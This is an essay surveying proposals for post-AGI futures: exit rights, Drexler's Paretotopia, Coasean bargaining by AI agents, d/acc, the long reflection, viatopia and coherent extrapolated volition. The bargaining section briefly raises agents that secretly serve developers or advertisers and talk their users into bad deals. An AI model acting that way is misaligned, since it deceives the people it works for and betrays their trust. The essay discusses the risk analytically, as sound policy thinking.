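A right to leave is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it or can't imagine using it. Alexander admits that children are the hardest case. UniGov therefore enforces strict child-rearing laws and sends every child a teacher who describes the other islands and explains how to leave. This is sensible, but it means that UniGov imposes something on every community, since somebody has to decide what counts as, in Alexander's words, a "non-brainwashed view of the world". In 1972, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, because more schooling would have threatened their way of life. Alexander's rules would probably not have allowed this.

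Digital minds make the problem much worse. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that someone could design them never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going. If a company ran a million such minds, a UniGov official could offer each of them a free ticket every day, and their rights would be fully respected on paper, but none of them would ever accept.

The framework could respond in a few ways, all of which make it more intrusive. It could ban designs that remove the wish to leave, but this would require inspecting every new mind, and a mind that loves its work might also never want to leave, and might be right not to. The framework could instead appoint guardians to take suffering minds out of harmful situations, as social workers do with children. The guardians would need a theory of which lives are good for which minds, which the framework relied on exit to avoid. A reasonable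 compromise may be to ban only the clearest abuses, such as creating minds that suffer but can't object, and accept that even this takes a side on what is good.

It isn't clear what leaving would mean for a mind that can be copied, since an owner could let one copy go and keep a thousand. Distance also complicates leaving, because a traveller who spends ten thousand years on the way to another star can't know what sort of society she will find there.

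### Why the powerful might agree to share

Rules of coexistence last only if the parties who could break them prefer to keep them. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) argued that AI could give those parties a strong reason to do so. Economists call a change *Pareto-preferred* if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopia" for the range of futures in which everyone would be far better off than today.

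Suppose two countries have half a unit of resources each. If the total grows by 50% and one country takes 90% of it, the other ends up with 0.15 units, less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold and one country takes 90%, the other still gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Taking 90% also gains the greedy country little if each doubling of its resources is worth about as much as the last, which economists call *logarithmic utility*. With *linear utility*, each extra unit is worth as much as the one before.

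In a starker case, an AI boom will produce a billion units of wealth, and a country can either accept a guaranteed tenth of it or fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. If the country loses, it keeps one unit.

| Utility | A sure tenth | A 50% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln(100,000,000) ≈ 18.4 | ½ × ln(1,000,000,000) + ½ × ln(1) ≈ 10.4 |
| Linear | 100,000,000 | about 500,000,000 |

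With logarithmic utility, the country should take the tenth unless its chance of winning a fight is above eight in nine, or about 89%. At even odds, it should settle for as little as 32,000 units, about 0.003% of the total. With linear utility, it should fight for everything if its chance of winning is above 10%.

Whether a country would fight depends partly on the size of the boom. With logarithmic utility, a sure tenth of the total is better than an even gamble on all of it only if the total is more than a hundred times what the loser keeps. If the boom produced just 20 units, the gamble would have an expected utility of 1.5 and the sure tenth only 0.7, so even a country with logarithmic utility would fight.

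Drexler's argument therefore works best for actors who can have enough. An AI system whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips can't, because its utility is linear in resources, and the same is roughly true of a total utilitarian. Such actors can still make peace, since war destroys things that both sides want. If two equally strong ones agree about their chances, each should accept half. But a little overconfidence can prevent a deal. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, no division will satisfy both unless they expect the war to destroy at least a sixth of everything. With logarithmic utility and the same beliefs about their chances, each would settle for about 0.025%.

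*Mapping Positive Visions* partly accepts the reply that everyone else could keep a few insatiable actors in check. But it warns that these actors will eventually want the resources other people are using, perhaps including the space those people live in, and then there will be nothing left to trade.

Concern for rank causes a different problem, because a thousandfold increase for both sides is worth nothing to someone who only wants to be ahead of a rival. In the example, taking a tenth could mean certain second place, so even a risky fight would look better. Drexler replies that growth can leave everybody's rank unchanged, with billionaires building starships and the world's poorest people having only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but not those who want a higher one, and two countries that want to be first can't both succeed. In a 2024 article,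 also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he concedes that a desire for power over others "remains problematic".

Drexler also says that decision-makers have to face the whole expansion as a single choice. At the usual growth rate of about 3.5% a year, a thousandfold increase takes two centuries, and governments would meet it as a long series of small steps, and might benefit from grabbing more at each one. With AI, the increase might fit within one planning horizon, but politicians would have to believe in it beforehand. Drexler wants people outside government to draft agreements early, in unofficial talks, so that officials have drafts to use when events discredit their old assumptions. Officials might then see that the South China Sea isn't worth a war. But they might also see that whoever leads when the boom begins could take nearly all of it, and start a final race for the lead.

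### Bargaining through AI agents

Most disagreements are much smaller than this, and people could settle many of them without moving to another island. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal that left both better off. In practice, people rarely make such deals because of *transaction costs*, the effort and expense of finding each other, negotiating, and making sure that everybody keeps the agreement. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that personal AI agents could do all this for almost nothing. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

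In one of Krier's examples, an agent must decide whether to send a delivery truck down a street where a child has asthma. If 200 households each ask five cents for the fumes, using the street costs $10. The agent would take a detour that costs $8, but if the detour costs $15, it would pay the households and send the truck through. A neighbour in labour on her way to hospital passes for free, because the other agents know their owners would want that. A city council could never write rules this detailed. He also thinks agents could help the weak to organise, since ten thousand residents could instantly form a bloc against a polluting factory.

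Obadia (2026) sets out a programme at ARIA, a British public research funder, to develop agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, says that much depends on whether agents work within platforms or across them. For example, an agent that can search only one shop's website will have trouble getting you a better price from another.

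An agent is also useful only if it's on your side. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals" such as developers, platforms and advertisers. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents quickly because switching will be easy. But users have to notice the disloyalty first, and an agent that has negotiated for you for ten years may be very good at justifying a bad deal to you.

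Some of Krier's solutions don't seem fully worked out. For example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs the consent of every homeowner nearby, and any of them could hold out for far more money. Krier suggests that each owner privately states a minimum, and that software combines these into one offer at a common price, so that owners gain nothing by exaggerating. But suppose ten owners would each accept $50,000 and one of them claims to need $150,000. If everybody has to agree, the common price rises to $150,000, and a developer willing to pay $2 million in total will still go ahead, so exaggerating triples that owner's payment.

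Faster computers won't fix this. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary system that pays for itself can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Krier's other safeguard, a regular tax on the price people claim, would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalize honest owners, such as a widow who really wouldn't sell her home for $10 million.

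The deeper difficulty is that people need rights before they can bargain over them. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours must pay it to stop, and if they have a right to clean air, it must pay them for permission to pollute. Krier recognises that who starts with which rights affects who ends up rich and what gets built. A poor farmer might sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money now. Krier would start from existing law, let democratic politics change it, give everyone a publicly funded basic agent, and use equal votes instead of money for matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. These are good suggestions, but people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about which matters should be for sale.

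Bargaining works well for noise and parking, where almost everybody accepts that the other side's wishes count, but much less well for moral disputes about whose wishes count. Someone who thinks factory farming is an atrocity could pay farmers to stop, but she may reasonably object to buying off people she regards as torturers, and paying them would also encourage others to threaten harm in order to be paid. The animals have no agents to bargain for them unless the law provides some.

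Krier would keep the state to enforce contracts and forbid things that no payment could make up for, such as making a pathogen that could kill millions. He admits that a state can always break its own promises, because no higher court can hold it to them. He hopes that automated audits and public records would discourage this, though records help only if somebody with enough power acts on them. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's blog, where the essay appeared, worried that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules.

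### Making defence easier than attack

The main attraction of *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, is that a community that can protect itself has less need of an enforcer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. Defensive technologies include vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to check what is true. He also cites Switzerland, where mountains made conquest difficult and helped local self-government survive.

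D/acc would also support the other proposals. If small communities are hard to conquer, exit rights are easier to protect. In the example with a billion units, a country with a 95% chance of winning should fight even with logarithmic utility, since the gamble then has an expected utility of 19.7. Paretotopia therefore depends on nobody having odds that good. Power is currently spread fairly widely among AI developers. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that at least three companies keep overtaking each other, and that developers who publish their models' weights keep catching up. It acknowledges that a very fast takeoff could end this.

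The strategy's weakness is that attack may be easier than defence. A defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one, and a new virus can spread around the world before anyone has made a vaccine. Distributing power also gives more people the means to do harm. Suppose a thousand groups can build a civilisation-ending weapon, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of using it each year. The chance of catastrophe within a century is then about 63%. Defences that stopped 99% of the attacks would reduce it to about 1%, but that success rate would be hard to achieve.

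Some defences also help attackers. A country with a perfect missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Drexler hopes for systems that are so clearly defensive that they don't frighten anybody. Air filters against disease may be one example, but nobody has shown that such systems exist for every threat.

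The balance between offence and defence may also differ from place to place. In a discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one participant guessed there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. That would help settled galaxies but not people on Earth in the meantime, who all live within reach of each other's weapons.

Buterin seems to share some of these doubts. In a January 2025 update, he proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI. In case that proved too weak, he also suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. This might be wise, but it would be a central control that no community could opt out of. *Mapping Positive Visions*, which favours spreading power, goes further and says that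 some centralisation may be unavoidable if attackers turn out to have the advantage over defenders. The best hope in that case, it says, would be that the right people end up in charge.

### Near resources for some values, distant ones for others

The essay *Stratified Utopia* develops the kind of moral trade in which most people keep the Milky Way and a small group takes the other galaxies. It calls values *mundane* if they concern particular people and places and need few resources, such as raising children, going to parties and visiting holy places. *Exotic* values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are better satisfied with more resources, wherever those resources are. People could therefore use Earth and its surroundings for mundane values and almost everything else for exotic ones.

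The essay imagines layers around the Earth, like those of an onion. The innermost is today's world, but without atrocities like factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries, then have mechanical bodies, then live in simulations. The outermost layers contain whatever our ideals turn out to require, which might not look like life at all.

When two sides favour different kinds of resource, both can do better than an equal split. Suppose each side values all of its favourite kind at 100 and all of the other kind at 1. If they split both kinds equally, each side gets 50.5. If each takes all of its favourite kind, both get 100. Many procedures would lead to this result, including a market, a negotiation, or a dictator who held both kinds of values.

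*Stratified Utopia* still gives the outcome only about a 5% chance, the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence at the time, 45% that they still want different things, and 30% that the division lasts. Competition for status could upset the division, since people who want to outdo their neighbours might try to acquire galaxies. The essay answers that rich people today compete over the price of what they own, not its weight, and that a house in Paris would probably still impress people more than a distant cloud of gas. The division would also last only if defence stayed easier than attack.

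Readers raised a more basic problem: some people would find others' utopias horrifying. One person sees wild nature as a place of horrific suffering, while another thinks a world managed by AI would be torture. The essay's author replied that people who worry about wild animals on that scale mostly care about the far larger numbers elsewhere, but had no good answer for those who don't. People also disagree about holy places. Some want a new temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands, and no number of galaxies would make up for losing the site.

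The proposal also leaves out part of ordinary morality. Many people with mundane values don't want more than one planet, but they also don't want anyone to torture digital minds, however far away, so they would not accept a deal that let the other side do whatever it liked in distant galaxies. Stratification would then need some rules that apply everywhere, and an enforcer who could travel billions of light years to uphold them.

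*Stratified Utopia* would also limit exit by keeping people ignorant of their options. It proposes firewalls that stop people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, to keep life in the inner layers authentic. Alexander's UniGov, by contrast, makes sure that every child hears about every island. The essay admits that the firewalls are unfair to people whose lives are worse than they could be, and suggests moving these people outward when they die, if they would agree to this on reflection. Somebody else would have to judge whether they would agree, since asking them would reveal the outer layers.

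## Can we aim for a stage from which better choices can be made later?

Even rules for coexistence settle a great deal in advance, such as who gets which galaxies and who enforces the agreement. Some writers would rather put such decisions off until society is safe and good at thinking, then let the people living at that time choose where to go. They want to preserve *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. An untouched galaxy can still become a nature reserve or a home for digital minds, but one already turned into machinery probably can't be changed back.

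### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity. *What is existential security?*, a summary of that part of the book, lists the phases as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. *Existential security* means that the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. During the *long reflection*, people who have reached that safety work out what to value before they make irreversible choices. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the idea, opens with Ord's description of these people as "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us".

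Ord wants people to be fairly confident about the broad shape of their goal before each step that could lock in much of the future, such as genetically improving the human species. He doesn't ask everyone to stop their other work and study ethics. Hospitals, elections and work on most inventions could carry on.

MacAskill's early version was grander. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) quotes him imagining perhaps ten billion people, far more intelligent than people are now, spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable while extinction risk is "basically zero". If humanity lasts a billion years, those 10,000 years would be only one part in 100,000 of its history. MacAskill wanted such patience because very clever people have been confidently wrong about morality. Aristotle, for example, thought hard about how to live and still defended slavery.

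*What We Owe the Future* describes a period of social experimentation. Its main features are quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many different cultures would try out different ways of living, and people could move fairly freely between them, which would give some evidence about which societies are better. No culture could grow strong enough to conquer the rest, and lying and brainwashing would be forbidden, especially to people in power. Humanity would spend centuries like this before spreading to the stars. MacAskill, the book's author, has since dropped the emphasis on length, because AI could do so much thinking that the process might take little calendar time.

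### What counts as a viatopia

He now treats the long reflection as one possible form of *viatopia*, his halfway stage towards a near-best future. In a footnote to the viatopia essay, Forethought defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. As in the *Better Futures* essays, "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of outcomes, judged from today. The expected value is calculated with the probabilities that a very intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

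The essays use a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A viatopia must have an expected value of at least 0.5 on this scale. Some invented societies illustrate what would meet this threshold.

| Prospects of the society | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of a future worth 0.9, 40% chance of extinction | 0.54 | Yes |
| Certainty of a future worth 0.3 | 0.30 | No |
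| 70% chance of a future worth 0.9, 30% chance of one worth −1 | 0.33 | No |
| A permanent regime that guarantees a future worth 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes |

Few people would say that the society in the top row, with a 40% chance of dying out, is on track. The bottom row is odder, because that society has no important choices left and can never reach a near-best future. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in April 2026, MacAskill described viatopia as a state on track for a future at least 90% as good as the best possible one. That version excludes the permanent regime in the bottom row and seems closer to what he wants.

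The footnotes adapt the definition for people with other moral views. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a benevolent dictatorship is wrong, no matter how well it turns out, can give it a low value. People who don't think futures can have numerical values can instead look for a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

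Nobody can measure the expected value of a society, so MacAskill also lists things that would probably raise it. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for what rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's *societal primary goods* would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for:

- plenty of wealth for everyone
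- advanced science and technology
- ways to prevent war and other contests that leave people worse off overall
- the means to make trades that benefit both sides
- very little risk of catastrophe

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many different futures possible, and its people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win in public debate over time. Decisions should help people get what they value as fully as possible. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

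MacAskill calls the list provisional. Most of it is easy to agree with, but the items can conflict. More technology can mean more ways to build a weapon, and a state strong enough to stop anyone from overturning the arrangements can also stop people from improving them. The list doesn't include a rule for which item should take priority.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, asked him whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous notion. MacAskill granted that it's mainly a framework for organising thought, but said it does rule some things out, such as handing the world to an AI built to maximise happiness. The essay had promised later ones on what a viatopia would look like in practice. In the interview he offered questions, which he considers more important than his current answers: how widely to spread power, which beings should have it, when to make the major decisions, and whether to make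 them by voting, by auction or in some other way. He thinks power should be widely spread. Others who worry about extinction would prefer a few actors, or even one, to guide humanity through the dangerous years, a view he calls "not insane". Aiming for viatopia therefore leaves open how widely to spread power, which is one of the biggest disagreements about how to get there.

### Using a short pause to get a longer one

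A society that isn't yet wise enough to reflect for a century might still agree to wait five years. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a beneficial version of lock-in escape velocity, the process by which a regime uses a short hold on power to get a longer one. People might get society to pause briefly or think a little harder. The slightly wiser society that resulted might see the value of a longer pause, and so on, until people were giving the biggest decisions as much thought as they deserve.

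For example, governments could agree that nobody may claim another star system for five years. During that time they could build better forecasting tools and learn to verify each other's promises, which would make it easier to negotiate a ten-year extension. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with each extension, the process will probably last, as would a regime with the same odds. But the chance of failure could also grow, because better rockets would make other star systems easier to reach. If it starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points each time, the process has only about a one-in-five chance of lasting six rounds.

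Both outcomes have some precedent. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 put several countries' territorial claims on hold, where they remain, though this is easier because few people want to live there. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency in 1981 and kept renewing it until 2012, which mostly served to keep the same people in power. Rulers who can postpone everyone else's decisions have a motive to keep doing so. Under bootstrapping, each extension of the pause therefore needs approval from people who would lose if the pause became an excuse for permanent rule.

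### Letting AI do the reflecting

In 2004, long before MacAskill wrote about viatopia, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving much of the reflection to an AI. He called the result humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Suppose you ask a stranger the way to the station because you want to get to Leeds. If she knows the trains are on strike, she can help you more by pointing to the bus stop, which is what you would ask for if you knew about the strike. Yudkowsky's AI would take this much further. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* quotes his definition, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

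People extrapolated in this way might still disagree, so the AI looks for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement that isn't countered by strong disagreement. It needs a lot of coherence to act, but much less to veto something that people would predictably regret. Suppose it predicts that, on reflection, 70% of people would want it to redesign human emotions, 20% wouldn't mind, and 10% would bitterly regret it. The 70% might not be enough to permit the redesign, and the 10% might be enough to veto it. If the AI finds no coherence, it should visibly fail instead of forcing an answer.

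Yudkowsky meant this as a starting process that would hand over to whatever humanity would want next. He also wanted people to be able to halt the AI before it did anything irrevocable, and he wanted a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and veto it.

The asymmetry is sensible if doing nothing is safe, since people can usually act later but can't always undo what they have done. It is less sensible if waiting is dangerous or cruel. For example, a stubborn minority could block the abolition of factory farming while animals continued to suffer. The Last Judge faces a related problem. If the result horrifies her, she can't easily tell whether the AI is wrong or she is. Aristotle, for instance, defended slavery and might well have vetoed a future without it.

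Before the machine can start, people must decide whether to extrapolate the values of only living humans or also those of animals and digital minds, and these options could produce very different futures. They also need a way to check that the AI has predicted what people would really endorse, rather than something subtly different that sounds as good. Yudkowsky admits that specifying the process is the hard part, and that his proposal might need replacing.

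*Mapping Positive Visions* describes a decentralised alternative in which each person has an AI that extrapolates only that person's wishes, and the AIs then bargain or hold a simulated democratic debate. This has the advantage that no single machine decides for everyone, but nothing in it would catch an error that everybody shares. If everyone in a society approved of slavery, for example, each slave owner's AI might simply give him a better-informed plan for running his estate.

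The long reflection and coherent extrapolated volition are more alike than they sound. A period of human reflection could decide how to set up the machine that does the extrapolating. Yudkowsky's approach might take days, while MacAskill's original version of the long reflection would take 10,000 years. Stocker considers a similar shortcut. By the estimates he cites, all the human brains in history have done about 10³⁶ computations, and a planet-sized computer could do 10⁴² per second, so it could repeat them all in a millionth of a second. But someone would have to build the computer first, and could make terrible mistakes on the way. Stocker also doubts that more computing power would solve moral philosophy the way it might solve a problem in pure mathematics.

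### Can safety come before the big choices?

Stocker's main objection is that people can't become safe without first making the choices that reflection was supposed to guide. They might need a world government or a single dominant power to remove the risk of nuclear war. They might also need much longer lives to live through a reflection lasting thousands of years, and enhanced brains to reason well enough. Each of these could change humanity permanently.

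The objection gets stronger as the reflection gets longer. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. For humanity to have a 90% chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to fall to about one in 950 per century, which is hard to imagine without drastic political change. At Ord's rate, a ten-year reflection would carry a risk of only about 2%. The years around an intelligence explosion would probably be more dangerous than that, but a short reflection can still tolerate a much higher risk per century than a long one.

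People can also choose safety measures that leave more room to change course. A treaty that lets inspectors into data centres for ten years closes off fewer futures than a permanent world army, though it also prevents fewer disasters. *Long reflection*, the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the topic, concludes from such trade-offs that it may not make sense to divide history into a stage for safety and a later stage for thinking. People would have to do both at once, and accept some permanent changes before they fully understood them. This drops the separate stages in Ord's plan but keeps its main advice, to avoid irreversible steps where reversible ones would do.

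### Would it take a stifling world government?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would be much more oppressive than its supporters realise. In the Overcoming Bias post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he points out that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. Millions of people bought cars, for example, and the modern world was built around them without anyone deciding that it should be. Undoing that would now cost a fortune. Preventing such changes for centuries would require controlling far more of life than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic would. Hanson says an authority with that much control would deserve to be called a "world government".

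Ord would presumably reply that he wants only minimal binding international rules, and only for steps that could lock in much of the future. But his own example of genetic improvement shows why Hanson's point is hard to answer. Parents would make that choice one child at a time, and a government would have to monitor every fertility clinic to stop them. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, although Chinese guidelines already forbade such editing.

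*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the reply that Hanson has different values, because he doesn't much want the future to be good by present human standards. That may explain why he dislikes the idea, but it doesn't show that a looser government could make the long reflection work. More usefully, Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. A temporary ban on claiming star systems would fit this, and MacAskill's bootstrapping could begin with it.

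*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people might think worse in a society without growth or competition. Farmers and engineers soon learn when their beliefs are wrong, because crops fail and bridges fall. Without such tests, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or make their followers look virtuous. If the economy stops growing, people can get richer only at each other's expense, so they will use moral arguments against each other. The essay favors reflecting while the economy grows and humanity settles space.

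The essay criticizes a harsh version of the idea, since MacAskill's plan doesn't clearly prohibit growth, and his list for viatopia includes abundance and science. The historical evidence is also mixed. The essay cites Japan, which made no great advance known to its author while it shut out most foreigners, but the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants there in 1683, about ten years before Leibniz did in Europe. Settling space while reflecting has a larger problem, because the first settlers might keep what they claimed forever. The essay's warning applies better to a ban on most change than to a delay in claiming galaxies.

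Even a mild delay requires people to accept it. Stocker doubts that 500 generations would give up their own interests for descendants further from them than they are from the builders of the pyramids. *Viatopia and Buy-In* replies that most people are content once they have enough, and that advanced AI could give them far more than enough while reflection continued. That is plausible for most people, but a single group could still break the agreement by sending probes to the best galaxies, and others who expected this would want to send theirs first. The agreement would therefore need enforcement even if most people were content.

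### Who decides when it is over?

Hanson warns that if ending the reflection requires a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. By the time of the decision, people might have grown used to a static world of debate and regard it as ideal. If a bare majority can end the reflection, it can impose its own idea of the good on everyone else. A fixed end date avoids both problems, but people may not be ready when it arrives. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Congress banned it at the first opportunity, but in the meantime ships had brought in tens of thousands more people, who had no say in the delay.

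Ord's case-by-case standard helps because it doesn't require all philosophical questions to be settled at a single point. People could decide how to treat digital minds long before they decided how to use distant galaxies. They could also start with a single galaxy, since a mistake there would do less harm than a mistake about all of them. Someone would still have to decide which steps needed permission, and *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests that this requires institutions nobody yet knows how to build.

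A rule against permanent rules has a similar difficulty. If a majority can repeal it, they can then make themselves rulers for life, but if nobody can, it is itself a permanent rule. MacAskill accepts something like the second option when he praises the US Constitutional Convention for locking in a method that left room for debate and change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish certain basic principles, including democracy, but it also allows the German people to replace the whole document. Lawyers dispute whether a replacement could drop the protected principles.

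So a society that wants to keep its options open has to rule out a few of them, above all giving someone unlimited power. That restriction seems worthwhile, but keeping options open may have other drawbacks. For example, a society might want to promise digital minds that nobody will ever own them, but the promise is worth much less to them if every generation can reconsider it. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, a reader suggested having "viatopia all the way down", where people never treat any answer as final. That would protect people from false certainty, but it would also stop them from making commitments that are valuable because they last.

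People may also reflect for as long as they like and still disagree. Stocker borrows an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some good values exclude each other. Athens let many of its citizens take part in politics, while Sparta demanded military discipline, and no city could have had the best of both. If Berlin is right, there is no single answer for people to find through the long reflection. MacAskill is very uncertain about this. He can imagine large numbers of people coming to agree, but also all eight billion ending up with different views. He thinks the most likely failure is that people accept an argument and then don't act on it, as many do with arguments for vegetarianism.

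Disagreement matters less for viatopia than for the original long reflection, because people who disagree can still trade. But if nobody expects agreement, the waiting period is better spent finding fair ways to divide resources and protecting against threats than searching for one correct theory.

### What does waiting cost?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by settling space later. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that computers powered by one star could run 10²⁵ human minds. Together the stars could support 10³⁸ minds, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be around 10¹⁴ lives a second.

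Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation produced equal value in every year for a billion years, 1% of the total would equal the value lost in a ten-million-year delay. He therefore thought that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

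The same reasoning favours a long reflection, provided it is safe. Waiting 10,000 years would lose about two parts in a million of the reachable universe, at the rate Ord thinks the expansion of space puts galaxies out of range. Even if the risk of catastrophe were only one in 950 per century, the chance of a catastrophe over those 10,000 years would be 10%, which is 50,000 times the fraction of the universe lost. If settling other stars would have prevented such a catastrophe, the danger of waiting matters much more than the lost galaxies.

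People alive now don't have billions of years. About 60 million die every year, and advanced AI might save many of them by curing ageing and disease. Bostrom recognised this long ago. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to his 2014 book, notes that concern for present people favours speed. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines this much more closely, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He argues that for them, building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

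A calculation shows why someone with this view could accept so much risk. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would either kill everyone or extend that to 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If each extra year matters less than the one before, with the value of a life growing as the square root of its length, the limit falls to about 83%.

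But this compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and people could also build it later. About 0.7% of people die in a year, so for someone who mainly wants to live long enough to benefit, another year of safety work is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster from 20% to 15%, but not if it reduces it from 5% to 4.9%. Bostrom's models also include safety progress and quality of life. Under many settings, the best policy in these models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait further. That makes sense if the worst off include the old and the sick, since an 85-year-old probably won't survive a ten-year delay and a 20-year-old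 almost certainly will.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration while ignoring how much it leaves out. Bostrom, apparently, replied that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also says in the post's introduction that he left out the impersonal analysis, which any overall judgement would have to include. That is a large omission, since he found in a 2003 paper that on an impersonal view even a small reduction in risk is worth an enormous delay. Even people who care only about the living should count more than years of life, because many of the living care what happens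 to their grandchildren and wouldn't put them at risk to live longer themselves.

MacAskill wants to slow the intelligence explosion itself, but he opposes the pause usually proposed, a halt to new training runs now. He told 80,000 Hours that less careful companies would catch up with the leaders during it. Chips would also pile up, so progress could be faster and more dangerous once somebody broke the agreement. He sees more promise in limiting the supply of chips, though that has some of the same problems.

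The interests of people alive now are mainly a reason not to delay cures, and a much weaker reason to rush decisions about how to divide up space or what permanent rights digital minds should have. A society could release a treatment for ageing as soon as it was ready and still leave distant galaxies unclaimed for a century, and hardly any patient would be worse off. But an AI able to develop the treatment might also help someone seize power. When the treatment can't be separated from that risk, MacAskill would accept slower cures to avoid a permanent bad outcome, which means some people would die who could have lived.

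## How can we tell whether a path leads in the right direction?

A society that puts off its biggest choices still has to make many smaller ones, and people need a way to tell whether these are steps forward. Political philosophers have argued for decades about a version of this problem, namely whether reformers need a picture of the ideal society before they can say what counts as an improvement.

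### Do reformers need an ideal?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper rejected *utopian engineering*, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, in favour of *piecemeal engineering*, which fights the worst evils one at a time. Small changes are easier to check. Suppose a city has cholera, slums and bad schools. A piecemeal mayor replaces the water pipes and counts the cholera cases for a year. If they don't fall, she has lost only the money spent on pipes and knows to try something else. A utopian mayor rebuilds the whole city at once. If people then get sicker, he can't tell which of a thousand changes is to blame, and he will be tempted to silence anyone who complains before the work is finished. Popper also thought that people agree about evils more easily than about ideals. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* makes a similar point about AI, since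 extinction and mass suffering are disasters under nearly all value systems, while ideas of a flourishing future differ widely.

MacAskill accepts much of this. In Forethought's viatopia essay, he notes that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to us, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. But he thinks piecemeal reform, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", isn't enough for the arrival of superintelligence. Many huge problems would come at once, and someone who works only on the most urgent one can't tell whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down so people can get better at coordinating.

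This is slightly unfair to Popper, who did want people to rank evils by how bad they were. The bigger problem for his method is a lack of time. The mayor needs a year to see whether the pipes work. If the number of digital minds doubles every six months, and a government needs five years to judge a law on them, there will be about a thousand times as many by the time it learns the law was a mistake.

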